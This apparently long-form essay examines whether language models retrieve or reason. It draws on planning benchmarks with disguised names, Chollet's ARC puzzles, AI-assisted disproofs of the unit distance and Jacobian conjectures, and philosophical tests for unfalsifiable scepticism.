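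A classical planning program works from the rules, so changing the names does not affect its results. A system that answers by retrieval has to find stored material that resembles the question, and the web has plenty of text about stacking blocks but very little about objects that crave one another. Kambhampati therefore reasoned that if models retrieve, changing the names should make retrieval much less effective and lower their scores.

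This prediction rests on three assumptions. First, neither the disguised problems nor close variants are in the training data. Second, a model finds relevant material mainly by name, because a model that recognized the problem by its structure could retrieve just as well under any names. Third, the disguise does not much impair a solver that really plans. The third assumption is true of planning programs but less obviously true of people, who would work more slowly with "attack the object that craves c" than with "pick up the red block". A moderate drop in performance is therefore compatible with planning, and only a near collapse is strong evidence of retrieval.

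*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested about ten ordinary language models on 600 problems with three to five blocks. GPT-4 solved 210 when the problems used ordinary names but only one when the names were disguised, or 26 if the prompt included a worked example. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did best with ordinary names, solving 376, but solved only five with disguised names. None of the ordinary models solved as many as 5 percent of the disguised problems.

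They also gave GPT-4 a key for translating the disguised terms back into the original ones. Language models are good translators, so a model that could combine translation with planning should have recovered most of its original score. GPT-4 reached only 10 percent. This result is better evidence against GPT-4's ability to plan than the original drop, because it is harder to attribute to the strange vocabulary.

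Then OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024. It solved 587 of the ordinary problems and 317 of the disguised ones. Valmeekam and colleagues worried that Mystery Blocksworld might have entered its training data, so they made a new version with random strings for names, and o1-preview still solved 224. But it solved fewer than a quarter of 110 larger problems with ordinary names that needed at least twenty moves. Of 100 problems with impossible goals, it recognized 27 as impossible and produced a full, necessarily wrong plan for 54.

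Later models have done much better on much harder problems. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems in eight planning domains, including Blocks World problems with up to 477 blocks. For the disguised version, they replaced all names with random strings. They gave the models no tools, checked every plan with a validation program, and compared the models with classical planners, including Scorpion Maidu, which won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

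| Solver | Problem set | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, disguised names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 600 small Blocks World problems | 210 | 1 |
| o1-preview | 600 small Blocks World problems | 587 | 317 |
| GPT-4.1 | 360 harder problems, eight domains | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 360 harder problems, eight domains | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 360 harder problems, eight domains | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 360 harder problems, eight domains | 245 | 231 |
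| Scorpion Maidu | 360 harder problems, eight domains | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than the competition winner under ordinary names and almost as many when the names were randomized. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, without special help, averaged about 97 percent on four sets of problems, including the older benchmark, Mystery Blocksworld. That benchmark's vocabulary has been public for years, though, so the results with freshly randomized names are better evidence.

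Someone could still defend retrieval by giving up the assumption about names. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's intermediate text and found that it consistently identified four of the eight domains, including Blocks World, from their structure alone. It might then have drawn on what it had learned about those four, but it never identified the others. If recognition were keeping its scores up, the disguise should have lowered them much more in the unrecognized domains. Adding up the results by domain shows that Gemini solved seven fewer disguised problems in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the recognized domains and from 141 to 134 in the unrecognized ones. Recognition therefore doesn't seem to explain much of its success.

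Names still affect some models' performance. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gradually replaced the names in 40 Blocks World problems with meaningless tokens. The success rate of Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model without o1's kind of training, fell from 67.5 to 40 percent. The sample is small, and the confidence intervals for the two figures just overlap. The lower figure is also far above GPT-4's near-zero result, perhaps because many of the problems needed only a few moves, or because meaningless names are less distracting than misleading ones. The size of the drop matters because a retrieval account that predicts only "some drop" would fit either result.

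Kambhampati quickly changed his mind about reasoning models. About a week after o1-preview came out, Valmeekam and colleagues wrote that earlier models were roughly "approximate retrievers" but that o1 seemed to have been trained as an "approximate reasoner". *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a follow-up from Kambhampati's group, makes the same distinction. This was a real concession, because he could have dismissed o1 with the argument from his essay earlier that year that training a model on planning problems only turns planning into retrieval.

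Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the new training more fully. A model writes many attempted solutions, each preceded by intermediate text, and an external program, the verifier, checks the final answers. Training then makes the model more likely to produce text like the attempts that ended in correct answers. They describe this as compiling the verifier's signal into the model's weights. They accept that this training improves answers but deny that a reader can treat the intermediate text as a record of how the model reached them.

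That denial led the group to test whether training a model on wrong intermediate text makes its answers worse, as it should if the text works as reasoning. They trained networks to find paths through mazes using a standard search algorithm called A\*. Each training example consisted of a maze, a record of the algorithm's search, and the path the algorithm found. They trained other networks on swapped records, so that each maze came with the record of a search through a different maze. These networks found paths about as well as those trained on the correct records, and sometimes better. Accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped records. In a similar result on question answering, pretrained Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned on incorrect intermediate steps did better than those fine-tuned on correct ones.

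These results are surprising and count in favor of the revised account, but they come from maze networks and fairly small models, so they may not carry over to the largest systems. They also concern a different question from the original dispute, since a network that planned well inside its layers while writing irrelevant text would give the same results. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes that Kambhampati calls such text "mumblings". If he is right, the evidence about Gemini's recognition of planning domains is also weaker, since Gemini may have recognized a domain without writing that it had.

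The group's own explanation of why intermediate text helps is less developed. They suggest, as a speculation, that it acts as a learned addition to the prompt. For a task T there may be an addition PA such that

P(solution correct given T + PA) > P(solution correct given T).

This inequality means that some extra text can improve a model's answers, which nobody disputes. The suggestion would be falsifiable only if it included a claim about which additions help.

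Kambhampati's original test was risky, and ordinary models failed it almost as badly as they could have. As late as 2025, GPT-4.1 solved none of the disguised problems, although it solved only 20 under ordinary names, so its score had little room to fall. The claim that language models in general can't plan is now false, because reasoning models are language models with further training, and GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps. The revised account makes testable claims about intermediate text, but it includes no test as sharp as renaming for deciding whether a reasoning model plans.

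### Chollet's puzzles

Chollet designed his puzzles so that stored answers would be of little use. A solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill in every enclosed shape, or to slide objects until they hit a wall. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the rules use only basic ideas that most people have from childhood, such as objects, counting and symmetry. The organizers also keep the official scoring puzzles off the web.

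Chollet introduced the puzzles in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which argues that skill at a task says little about intelligence if a developer can produce the skill with enough training data. He later described a language model as a store of vector programs. On this view, a language model on its own should do badly on the puzzles, however large its store, because each puzzle calls for a new program. The prediction assumes that the puzzles' secret rules are not too close to rules the model has learned. This assumption is especially delicate for Chollet because he allows that models can retrieve programs lying between the stored ones.

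For about five years the prediction held up well. GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only about 5 percent in 2024, though it was far more capable in most other respects. A result like this can strongly support a bold account, because someone who attributed general reasoning to GPT-4o would have expected it to solve puzzles that many children can do.

In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent within the competition's cost limit, and 87.5 percent with about 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained it on three quarters of the public training puzzles. Those puzzles are meant for practice, and the test puzzles follow different rules, but the training makes it harder to say how unfamiliar the format was to o3.

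Chollet responded the same day in the announcement by ARC Prize, the organization that runs the benchmark. He called the result a surprising and important jump, and wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. He said people would have to update their intuitions about AI. He attributed the jump to o3's ability to combine stored programs into new ones, which earlier language models lacked. He guessed that o3 searched through many possible chains of thought before it answered, perhaps guided by a second model that evaluated them, somewhat as the game-playing system AlphaZero searches through possible moves.

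Whether this guess was right affects Chollet's claim about language models on their own. If o3 ran a separate search procedure, its result did not count against the claim. If o3 was a language model that had learned to write a long stretch of text before answering, a language model on its own had solved the puzzles, and the claim was true only of models without that training. OpenAI did not publish enough detail to settle this, but reasoning models of the second kind do exist. Kambhampati and colleagues describe DeepSeek-R1 as generating one sequence of intermediate tokens and then an answer, and it solved 93 of the disguised planning problems that GPT-4.1 failed.

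Chollet's response also included a forecast that critics could check. He suggested that o3 might score below 30 percent on the next version of the benchmark, even with heavy computation, and he thought a smart person with no training would still score over 95 percent. He did not think o3 was a general intelligence, partly because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

The forecast was correct by a wide margin. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025) reported that o3 scored 3 percent. The comparison is imperfect because the o3 that OpenAI released publicly differed from the version tested in December and ran with much less computation. Still, a system that had fully acquired the general ability to write new programs should not have dropped so far on puzzles of the same format.

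By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The forecast was about o3, so this score doesn't contradict it, but it does show that such a forecast can quickly stop being useful.

The third version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, replaced grids with worked examples with small interactive environments. These come without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all the environments and frontier models scored under 1 percent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. In November 2026, Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 percent on the standard setup. Astra scored 70.3 percent on the same setup and 100 percent on one adapted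 for OpenAI's models.

The gap between Astra's two scores complicates any claim about what a model can't do. Astra missed almost a third of the available score with the standard software connecting it to the environments, and none with the adapted software. A deflationist could attribute some of the improvement to the adapted software itself, while an inflationist could equally say that the standard software prevented the model from showing an ability it already had. Neither can use the scores without first saying which setup their prediction was about.

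Chollet's first prediction was risky, and it came true for the models it was originally about. He conceded the o3 result at once and made a new forecast that also came true. It is less clear whether any future score could count against his broader outlook. He has said that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. That demanding standard could in principle be met, but a score on a single benchmark can't show that it has been, because someone can always try to build another. The time it took for a model to do well on each set of puzzles is still informative. It was about five years for the first set, about eleven months for the second, on which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 percent in February 2026, and eight months for the third.

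Kambhampati and Chollet came to make much the same distinction, between ordinary language models and those trained to work through a problem before answering. The results support this distinction, and both men were open about having changed their positions. But it was hard to predict. Someone who read in early 2024 that language models only retrieve, and concluded that AI systems would keep failing at unfamiliar puzzles and disguised planning problems, was wrong about both by the end of the year.

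## Can "pattern retrieval" be stretched to cover any new result?

Kambhampati and Chollet both revised their accounts when reasoning models passed tests that ordinary models had failed. Another defender of retrieval might instead keep the account and broaden the meaning of "retrieval". When a model unexpectedly solves a problem, the defender can say that the answer was in the training data. If a search finds no copy, the defender can say that the data may have contained a similar answer, the method, or at least the general pattern of reasoning. If that fails too, the defender can still call the solution a remix of things people had written.

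| What was supposedly in the training data | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|
| The answer | A thorough search of the data finds no copy |
| A similar answer | Nothing in the data comes close, on a measure the defender chose beforehand |
| The method | The solution needs a technique that nobody had published |
| The pattern of reasoning | The solution contains a kind of step that no earlier argument contains |
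| The ingredients of a remix | Nothing, if words and symbols count as ingredients |

The claims get weaker from top to bottom. If the exact answer was in the data, so were its method, its pattern of reasoning and its ingredients, but the reverse doesn't hold. Weaker claims are more likely to be true, but they rule out less. The last two claims are true of almost everything human mathematicians publish, so they can't support a contrast between models and people.

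The phrase "pattern matching" already covers entries far down this table. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, use it for language models' ability to translate "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair", an ability they call astonishing. A deflationist who uses the phrase this broadly denies the model few abilities.

None of the five claims predicts success or failure until someone connects it to performance. "The method was in the data" could mean that models succeed only where the method was in the data, which predicts failure on any problem that needs a new one. It could also mean that they succeed wherever it was, which predicts a huge number of successes. After a success, someone defending the claim can point out that the method was in the data without choosing between these readings.

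Two mathematical results from 2026 are good test cases because both problems had been open for decades and other people have checked the solutions.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He showed that a suitably scaled square grid gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models, a general-purpose reasoning model, had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is positive and stays fixed as n grows. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős's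 problems without preparing it for this one.

Nine mathematicians explain the construction and comment on it in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, which are the numbers a + bi with a and b whole. The model replaced them with number systems of higher and higher degree. The numbers in such a system form a regular lattice in a space of f dimensions (over the complex numbers), where f grows with the degree. The construction takes the lattice points in a bounded region and projects them onto the plane. If the system contains many numbers u of size exactly 1, there will be many pairs of points x and x + u, and each such pair is one unit apart. With the right systems, there are at most Aᶠ points and roughly Bᶠ pairs or more, where B is larger than A and neither depends on f. So

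log(pairs) ÷ log(points) ≥ log B ÷ log A > 1,

and the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount, however many points there are.

Anyone who thought that models can only reproduce recorded answers should have predicted failure here, and would have been wrong. Noga Alon writes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem, and the common belief was that Erdős was right. The training data could contain a forgotten disproof, but that is very unlikely.

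In a sense, a similar answer already existed, since Thomas Bloom calls the construction a natural, though "highly non-trivial", generalization of Erdős's grid. But Sawin explains that the obvious way to adapt the grid, which is to choose one richer number system and take more and more points from it, only gives Erdős's bound again. This is true of any such system, so there is no apparent reason to try a whole sequence of them. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample and thought of increasing the degree, but he found the idea "very scary" and made no progress. Before the result, a theory of retrieval by similarity would most naturally have predicted that the model would offer the grid and repeat the prevailing view that nothing beats it.

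The claim about methods fits the result much better. Number theorists already knew how to construct the number systems. Others had used infinite towers of such systems to build error-correcting codes and sphere packings, and Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used an argument like the one that produces the numbers of size 1. Victor Wang thinks the model's intermediate text probably shows that it used published work by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. But Alon and colleagues identify the growing degree as a new ingredient. Whether "the method" was in the data therefore depends on how specifically one describes it. The data included the use of towers of number fields, but apparently not their use to place points in a plane.

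Timothy Gowers had thought that the problem seemed to need a major new idea. In April 2026, someone who agreed with him and held that models only apply known methods would have predicted failure. Someone who held the same view of models but suspected that known methods were enough would have had no prediction, because few people think that models find every solution known methods allow. The first person can still save the theory by saying that they misjudged the problem. That is reasonable once, but it shows that the prediction depended on knowing what kind of solution an open problem has, which people usually find out by solving it.

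The claim about patterns of reasoning is even harder to falsify. Looking for a counterexample and generalizing a known construction are both familiar moves, and Arul Shankar calls the proof very "human". The claim would have fitted any proof the nine mathematicians could follow, since any such proof would also use familiar moves. Tsimerman warns that people are always tempted to look at a proof and "declare it obvious after the fact".

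Melanie Matchett Wood gives both sides reason for caution. She believes a group of experts like the nine would have found the counterexample if they had come together to look for one and spent a similar amount of time on it. She also points out that the result doesn't show how often AI has wrongly claimed to have a proof. A theory of what models can do has to predict those failures too.

### The Jacobian counterexample

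The second problem, which Fortune (2026) traces to Ott-Heinrich Keller's 1939 work, concerns polynomial maps. These use only addition and multiplication to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map is locally reversible, so two inputs that are close enough together never give the same output. The conjecture held that if the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map is reversible everywhere.

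In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map in three variables that is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that he credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different inputs to the output (−1/4, 0, 0). Checking this takes a few minutes of algebra.

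The map is hard to find, as Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Its polynomials have degree up to seven, so the determinant could have had degree 18. For the determinant to be constant, about 1,300 coefficients have to vanish. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients, so the map's three polynomials have only 360 to adjust. There are far more conditions than adjustable coefficients, and Tao concluded that a brute-force search was unlikely to find such a map.

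Mathematicians later found a geometric explanation. After some changes of variable, the map multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to give a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, L₁L₂L₃, and any of them could be the original linear polynomial, so three inputs share one output. If the linear and quadratic polynomials have no root in common, you can still tell which root came from which polynomial after a small change to the cubic, so the map is locally reversible. Surprisingly, the space of polynomials can be cut down to something equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, and Tao says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for that.

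Here again the exact answer was almost certainly not in the training data. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) reports that Claude, when asked what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample, replied that nobody had found one. This is weak evidence, since a model can't reliably report what it trained on, but a model that had learned the counterexample as a known fact should not have said that.

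People soon proposed a similar answer. In a forum comment, j2kun quoted a chatbot's statement that the seed was "almost certainly" an example that the Russian mathematician Vitushkin had published in 1999. Someone replied that nobody could know, because Alpöge and Mathew had not shared their conversation with Fable. Vitushkin's example used rational maps, which allow division, so it was not a counterexample to the conjecture. It could still have been the starting point, and a record of the conversation might show whether it was. Without one, the only evidence for the suggestion is that the two examples look alike. Before July, Vitushkin's example had not led people to expect that a model would disprove the conjecture.

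The claim about methods is harder to assess here than for the unit distance problem. Multiplying polynomials is very old mathematics, but the explanation in terms of multiplication came after the map, and Fable may have found the map in some other way.

Another deflationary explanation doesn't mention the data. On a podcast, Olivia Buzek of IBM said of the Jacobian conjecture that "the model tried more things" than people had. If she meant coefficients, Tao's count makes her claim very implausible. If she meant ideas, she may be right, but then much of the explanation is how the model chose which ideas to try. Her claim would make a testable prediction if she added that success depends mainly on the number of attempts, because a developer could vary that number and count the solutions.

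### A reply that fits every outcome

Deflationists have used several of these moves at once. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue that language models only appear to perform abduction, or inference to a hypothesis that would explain the evidence. They then ask, as an objection to their own view, why models that are just stochastic parrots would sometimes outperform people on reasoning tasks.

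They answer that a model could have encountered many examples in training. They discuss GPT-4's excellent results on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns. They suggest that the training data may have contained descriptions of such problems, that it may have contained the patterns underlying them, or that developers may have fine-tuned the model to succeed. Any of these suggestions might be correct, and OpenAI could check at least the first and the last. But the suggestion about underlying patterns could be made about any test a model passes, because every test that has right answers has some pattern underlying them.

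The reply contains the beginning of a prediction, which is that people can adapt to a twist unlike anything in the training data, while the model "may fail". No result could contradict "may fail". To be falsifiable, the prediction would have to specify the twist and how much performance would drop. The planning problems with randomized names were roughly such a test, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well on them as on problems with ordinary names. Floridi and colleagues also say that such successes are often "a sign of overfitting to common patterns". In machine learning, overfitting means doing well on training examples and noticeably worse on new ones, so this claim could also be made measurable.

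Two of their other replies are harder to turn into predictions. They write that when models improve, the imitation of human reasoning becomes more convincing. They also write that if future models included some kind of "abduction engine", this would "only reinforce our point", because it would show that genuine abduction requires an addition to current models. So they can treat a failure as evidence against reasoning, a success as better imitation, and a redesign that produced real abduction as confirmation that it had been missing. They limit their claims to current models that work by predicting tokens, and they accept that new approaches may make the analysis outdated. But they don't say what a token-predicting model could do to change their minds.

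### The mimicry trap

Gilestro calls this way of treating evidence the "mimicry trap". Someone starts out committed to the view that a certain kind of thing can't have some capacity. When the thing does what would count as evidence of the capacity in anyone else, the person reclassifies it as imitation, contamination or surface patterns, in a way that no possible evidence could overcome.

His historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston whose poetry was so accomplished that printers refused to believe she had written it. Eighteen prominent men examined her in 1772 and attested that she wrote the poems. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the arguments, and that nothing in the AI debate compares to the wrong done to her.

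He offers seven tests for recognizing the trap.

| Test | Question for the sceptic |
|---|---|
| Falsifiability | What evidence would change your mind? |
| Invisible absence | Do you claim that an unobservable quality is missing? |
| Ontological precedence | Does your conclusion follow from what the thing is, whatever it does? |
| Consistency | Would you apply this standard to people? |
| Goal-posts | Did your criteria change after a system met them? |
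| Mechanism | Do you object to how it works rather than to what it does? |
| Contamination | Do you treat having learned something as disqualifying? |

In his view, a position falls into the trap if it fails any one of the first three tests. The other four matter only when someone fails them habitually, because a single objection about mechanism or contamination may well be right. The claim that the exact answer was in the data passes the first test, but the claim that every output is a remix fails it.

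The contamination test is less fair than it looks. Gilestro observes that people also learn from education and nobody holds it against them. But schools do disqualify a student who has seen the exam paper, so applying that rule to models is consistent. Models have read far more than any student, though, so the rule will disqualify them more often.

The *concession test* condenses the first three tests into one challenge. The sceptic has to imagine that models keep improving as they have for five years, until they match or exceed human experts even on unfamiliar kinds of problem. At what point would the sceptic concede that this is no longer mimicry? Gilestro places three conditions on the answer:

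1. It must be operational, meaning that someone could run the test and measure the outcome.
2. It must be consistent, so that a person or an animal who met the criterion would also get credit for it.
3. The sceptic must specify it in advance and promise to update if a system meets it.

A retrieval theorist could meet all three. She might agree to give up her account if a model trained only on text from before a certain date solves an open problem with a technique that a panel of experts can't find in any earlier work. But most working mathematicians never invent a technique that is new in this sense, so if applying known techniques is retrieval, she has to say that most mathematicians retrieve too.

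Gilestro also has a more formal argument, about sceptics who grant that a system does everything an intelligent agent does but insist that it lacks some further essence. Let E be the claim that the system has the essence, and let D be all the evidence about its behaviour and internal mechanisms. If the essence makes no observable difference, then

P(D given E) = P(D given not-E).

The likelihood ratio is 1, so by Bayes' rule P(E given D) = P(E). No amount of data will change the probability the sceptic first gave to E, which statisticians would call not identifiable from the data. Scientists accept many things they can't see, such as electrons and genes, but the existence of those things affects what scientists expect to observe.

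The mathematics is right, but it shows only that the data can't settle the question. Something can be real even if one kind of evidence can't detect it. A perfect forgery of a banknote would pass every inspection and still be a forgery because of where it came from, though there could be other evidence of its origin, such as a confession or a printing press in a cellar. Gilestro can therefore say that a sceptic who appeals to a model's history has to show what difference the history makes. Retrieval theorists often can, because whether a solution was in the training data is a factual question about files, even if the developer keeps them secret. The argument therefore counters the claim that models lack some essence, but it doesn't refute a specific claim about retrieval.

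Gilestro's tests are worth trying on the seven sceptical positions he considers strongest. Five of these are that models lack grounding in perception and action, have no goals of their own, don't recognize norms of correctness as norms, have no bodies, and don't take part in social practices. The other two are that training on next-token prediction may produce a simulator of discourse rather than a participant in it, and that benchmarks reward fluency and test-taking.

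The position about bodies holds that a system that has never had a body can't mean what we mean. This conclusion depends on what the system is, not on what it does, so the position fails the third test, and failing one test is supposed to be enough. Yet Gilestro calls the position legitimate and outside his topic, as long as its defenders treat it as a thesis about meaning and don't use it to deny that models can do things. This exemption is sensible, but it isn't part of the tests, and it would also cover much of what Floridi says. Floridi's thesis doesn't limit performance either, and he ends up in the trap mainly because he uses the word "intelligence" for what models lack.

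In other cases, Gilestro is more lenient than his own conditions allow. He counts the positions about grounding, norms and the training objective as open empirical questions. For the training objective, the relevant evidence is supposed to be which behaviours emerge. That is not yet a test with a measurable outcome, because a good enough simulator of discourse would behave like a participant. The position about benchmarks meets his conditions much better. If high scores reflect test-taking skill, they should fail to predict how well a model does at real work, and anyone with both sets of figures can check. So the conditions are useful, but they don't sort positions automatically, and most of the effort goes into stating each position precisely enough to apply them.

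### When blaming the data is reasonable

Contamination is a real problem, and it is legitimate to raise it. Gilestro accepts that models memorize particular benchmark questions, and he distinguishes routine checks for this from a "blanket" dismissal that no evidence could answer. Evaluators can write new questions after a model's training, audit the training data, or plant canary strings, unique pieces of text that show up in a model's output if it has trained on the file containing them.

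In one example he describes, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a mathematical research agent built on Gemini Deep Think on 700 problems from Erdős's list that were marked as open. It produced apparently new solutions to five, which mathematicians verified. Feng and colleagues also checked the agent's reasoning traces for signs that it was reproducing work it had seen, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism". The small number of new solutions also gives a sense of the failures that Wood was worried about.

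Gilestro suggests that formal verification, in which a computer program checks every step of a proof, gradually narrows the contamination defence. That seems wrong, because a proof checker only establishes that a proof is correct, and a copied proof can be correct too. The defence narrows when a model proves something nobody had proved before, and confirming that the result is new requires a search of the literature.

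*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system that coordinates many AI agents, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. After OpenAI's result on the unit distance problem, the system's developers ran it on the same problem with the internet switched off. Over 15 rounds of exploration, it arrived at the same central approach as OpenAI's model. The agents couldn't look the proof up, but Gemini could have seen it in training unless its training data predated OpenAI's announcement in May 2026. A deflationist can fairly raise this objection, because Google could settle it by saying when the training data ends.

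Theories also have to be able to change. A deflationist who used to say that models retrieve answers, and now says that they retrieve methods, may have learned something. Such a revision is more than an ad hoc rescue if it rules out results that have not come in yet and its defender would accept those results as refuting it. Kambhampati's and Chollet's revisions led to new experiments or forecasts. Saying that a model "must have seen something similar", without a measure of similarity, leads to neither.

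Gowers provides the material for a good revision, although he isn't defending a theory of retrieval. He suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the shortest sufficient set of hints takes k bits to write down, and the expert then needs time t to finish, the difficulty is roughly

2ᵏ + t.

The first term is 2ᵏ because an expert with no hints could try every sequence of k bits. "Look for a counterexample" is a hint of about one bit, or somewhat more since hardly anyone thought the conjecture was false. Gowers guesses that the unit distance problem needed a fairly short set of hints. He thinks Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of Erdős's related conjecture on distinct distances would have needed a much longer set, because it involved several surprising ideas.

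This suggests a testable deflationary account, in which models can draw on almost all of the literature and try a great many approaches, but solve only problems that need a short set of hints. The Jacobian counterexample may fit this account too, since the hints might be to look for a counterexample, think of multiplying polynomials, and take a suitable slice. But nobody has measured the length of the hints, and people who already know a solution tend to underestimate how much help they would have needed. The account would be wrong if a model produced a proof that experts agreed needed a long set of hints, using a measure of length they had chosen beforehand. Gowers did not expect such a limit to last. In May 2026 he bet that AI would soon solve many problems that people would find hard to explain away as easier than expected.

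Gilestro describes a bumblebee experiment that shows how to set up this kind of test. Bees watched a demonstrator roll one of the farther balls to a target for a reward. When the bees were alone, they rolled the closest ball. Exact copying predicted that they would choose the farther ball, and a more flexible kind of learning predicted the closest one, so their choice could have counted against either account.

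### Excuses for failure

An inflationist can explain away a model's failures as easily as a deflationist can explain away its successes. The inflationist can say that the prompt was confusing, that something interfered with an ability the model has, that people make the same mistake, or that the model may have a thinner form of the capacity than ours, which doesn't include this task.

Grzankowski and colleagues defend several such explanations. They respond to what they call the robustness strategy, in which a critic finds a task that a model should manage if it had some capacity, shows that the model fails, and becomes less confident that it has the capacity. Their reply uses the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between *competence*, the underlying ability, and *performance*, what someone does on a given occasion. A tired mathematician may get a sum wrong without having lost the ability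 to add. Similarly, a model might have the capacity but fail because of extra demands in the task, limits on computation, or competing internal mechanisms.

Inflationists' explanations for a model's failures should be judged by the same standard as deflationists' appeals to contamination. Blaming tokenization for miscounted letters is reasonable because the claim can be tested. An inflationist can also reasonably blame the prompt if she can describe a better one before trying it. If she tries fifty prompts and reports the one that worked, she is doing the same thing as a deflationist who, after each of the model's successes, searches the literature for something similar.

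Comparing models' mistakes with human ones can even help the deflationist. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon refuses to operate on the injured boy because "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have given the same answer even when people changed the riddle so that the mother had died or the surgeon was explicitly a man. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with asking people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answer "two", although the ark was Noah's. The researchers suggest that in both cases the question triggers a learned answer too quickly. This is plausible, and it shows that something able to reason can still make such a mistake. But a learned answer triggered by a familiar question is also what a deflationist means by retrieval. The two sides agree about what happened with this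 riddle but disagree about how much of the models' other behaviour works the same way.

Grzankowski and colleagues are more convincing when they say that debunking arguments often assume what they set out to prove. One such argument is that talk of reasoning is superfluous because training on next-token prediction already explains what a model does. This works only if the two explanations compete and the one about training is better, and often they don't compete. Someone can explain why a woman reached for a glass by describing her neurons, and it will still be true that she was thirsty. Similarly, predicting the next word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a small logic problem. A critic who says the model didn't reason because it was predicting a word has assumed that it didn't predict the word by reasoning.

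Another kind of argument is that understanding requires a certain history or a body, and that models have neither. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that cognitive scientists can't yet say with confidence what capacities like understanding require, so an inflationist doesn't have to accept the requirement.

Neither reply works against a precise retrieval account. Grzankowski and colleagues distinguish "superficial pattern matching" from general remarks about token prediction. They accept that a hypothesis of pattern matching predicts that performance will fall after small changes to the task. This hypothesis competes with the hypothesis that the model has a general ability, and researchers can choose between them by testing whether performance falls after such changes.

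Their own position, "modest inflationism", is that people can legitimately attribute some mental states to models, as long as those states are undemanding, such as beliefs and desires. They are much more cautious about consciousness. One undemanding account of belief, from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, is that believing something means having an internal state that represents it, can be true or false, and has the effects we ordinarily expect beliefs to have.

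The claim that a model has a particular belief makes predictions. Suppose someone claims that a model believes a museum closes at five. If researchers altered the internal state that supposedly carries this belief, the model should give a different closing time, plan an afternoon in the city differently, and recommend a different train home. If only its answer about the closing time changed, the claim that it had a belief would look doubtful.

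The general thesis, that models can and sometimes do have such states, is much harder to refute. One good example would make it true, but no number of failures could make it false, because the next state examined might qualify. Its defenders also have some freedom in choosing which account of belief to apply, just as a deflationist has some freedom in choosing what counts as similar. Grzankowski and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. They ask whether, if "belief" just means whatever satisfies an undemanding definition, it is trivial that a system satisfying the definition has beliefs. They answer that the definition picks out a real mental kind, which exists regardless of how we use the word. That claim would be substantive if it came with a prediction about what else such systems have in common, beyond the properties in the definition, but they don't offer one.

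They do say what would defeat them. Attributing minds to models would be a mistake if failures of robustness "decisively undermined" the connection between what models do and what we attribute to them. They don't say how many failures, or what kind, would be decisive. Gilestro recommends asking almost the same question, which is what failures would justify lowering our estimate of a model's intelligence, but he doesn't answer it either.

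## Does interpolation in high dimensions erase the line between retrieval and generalization?

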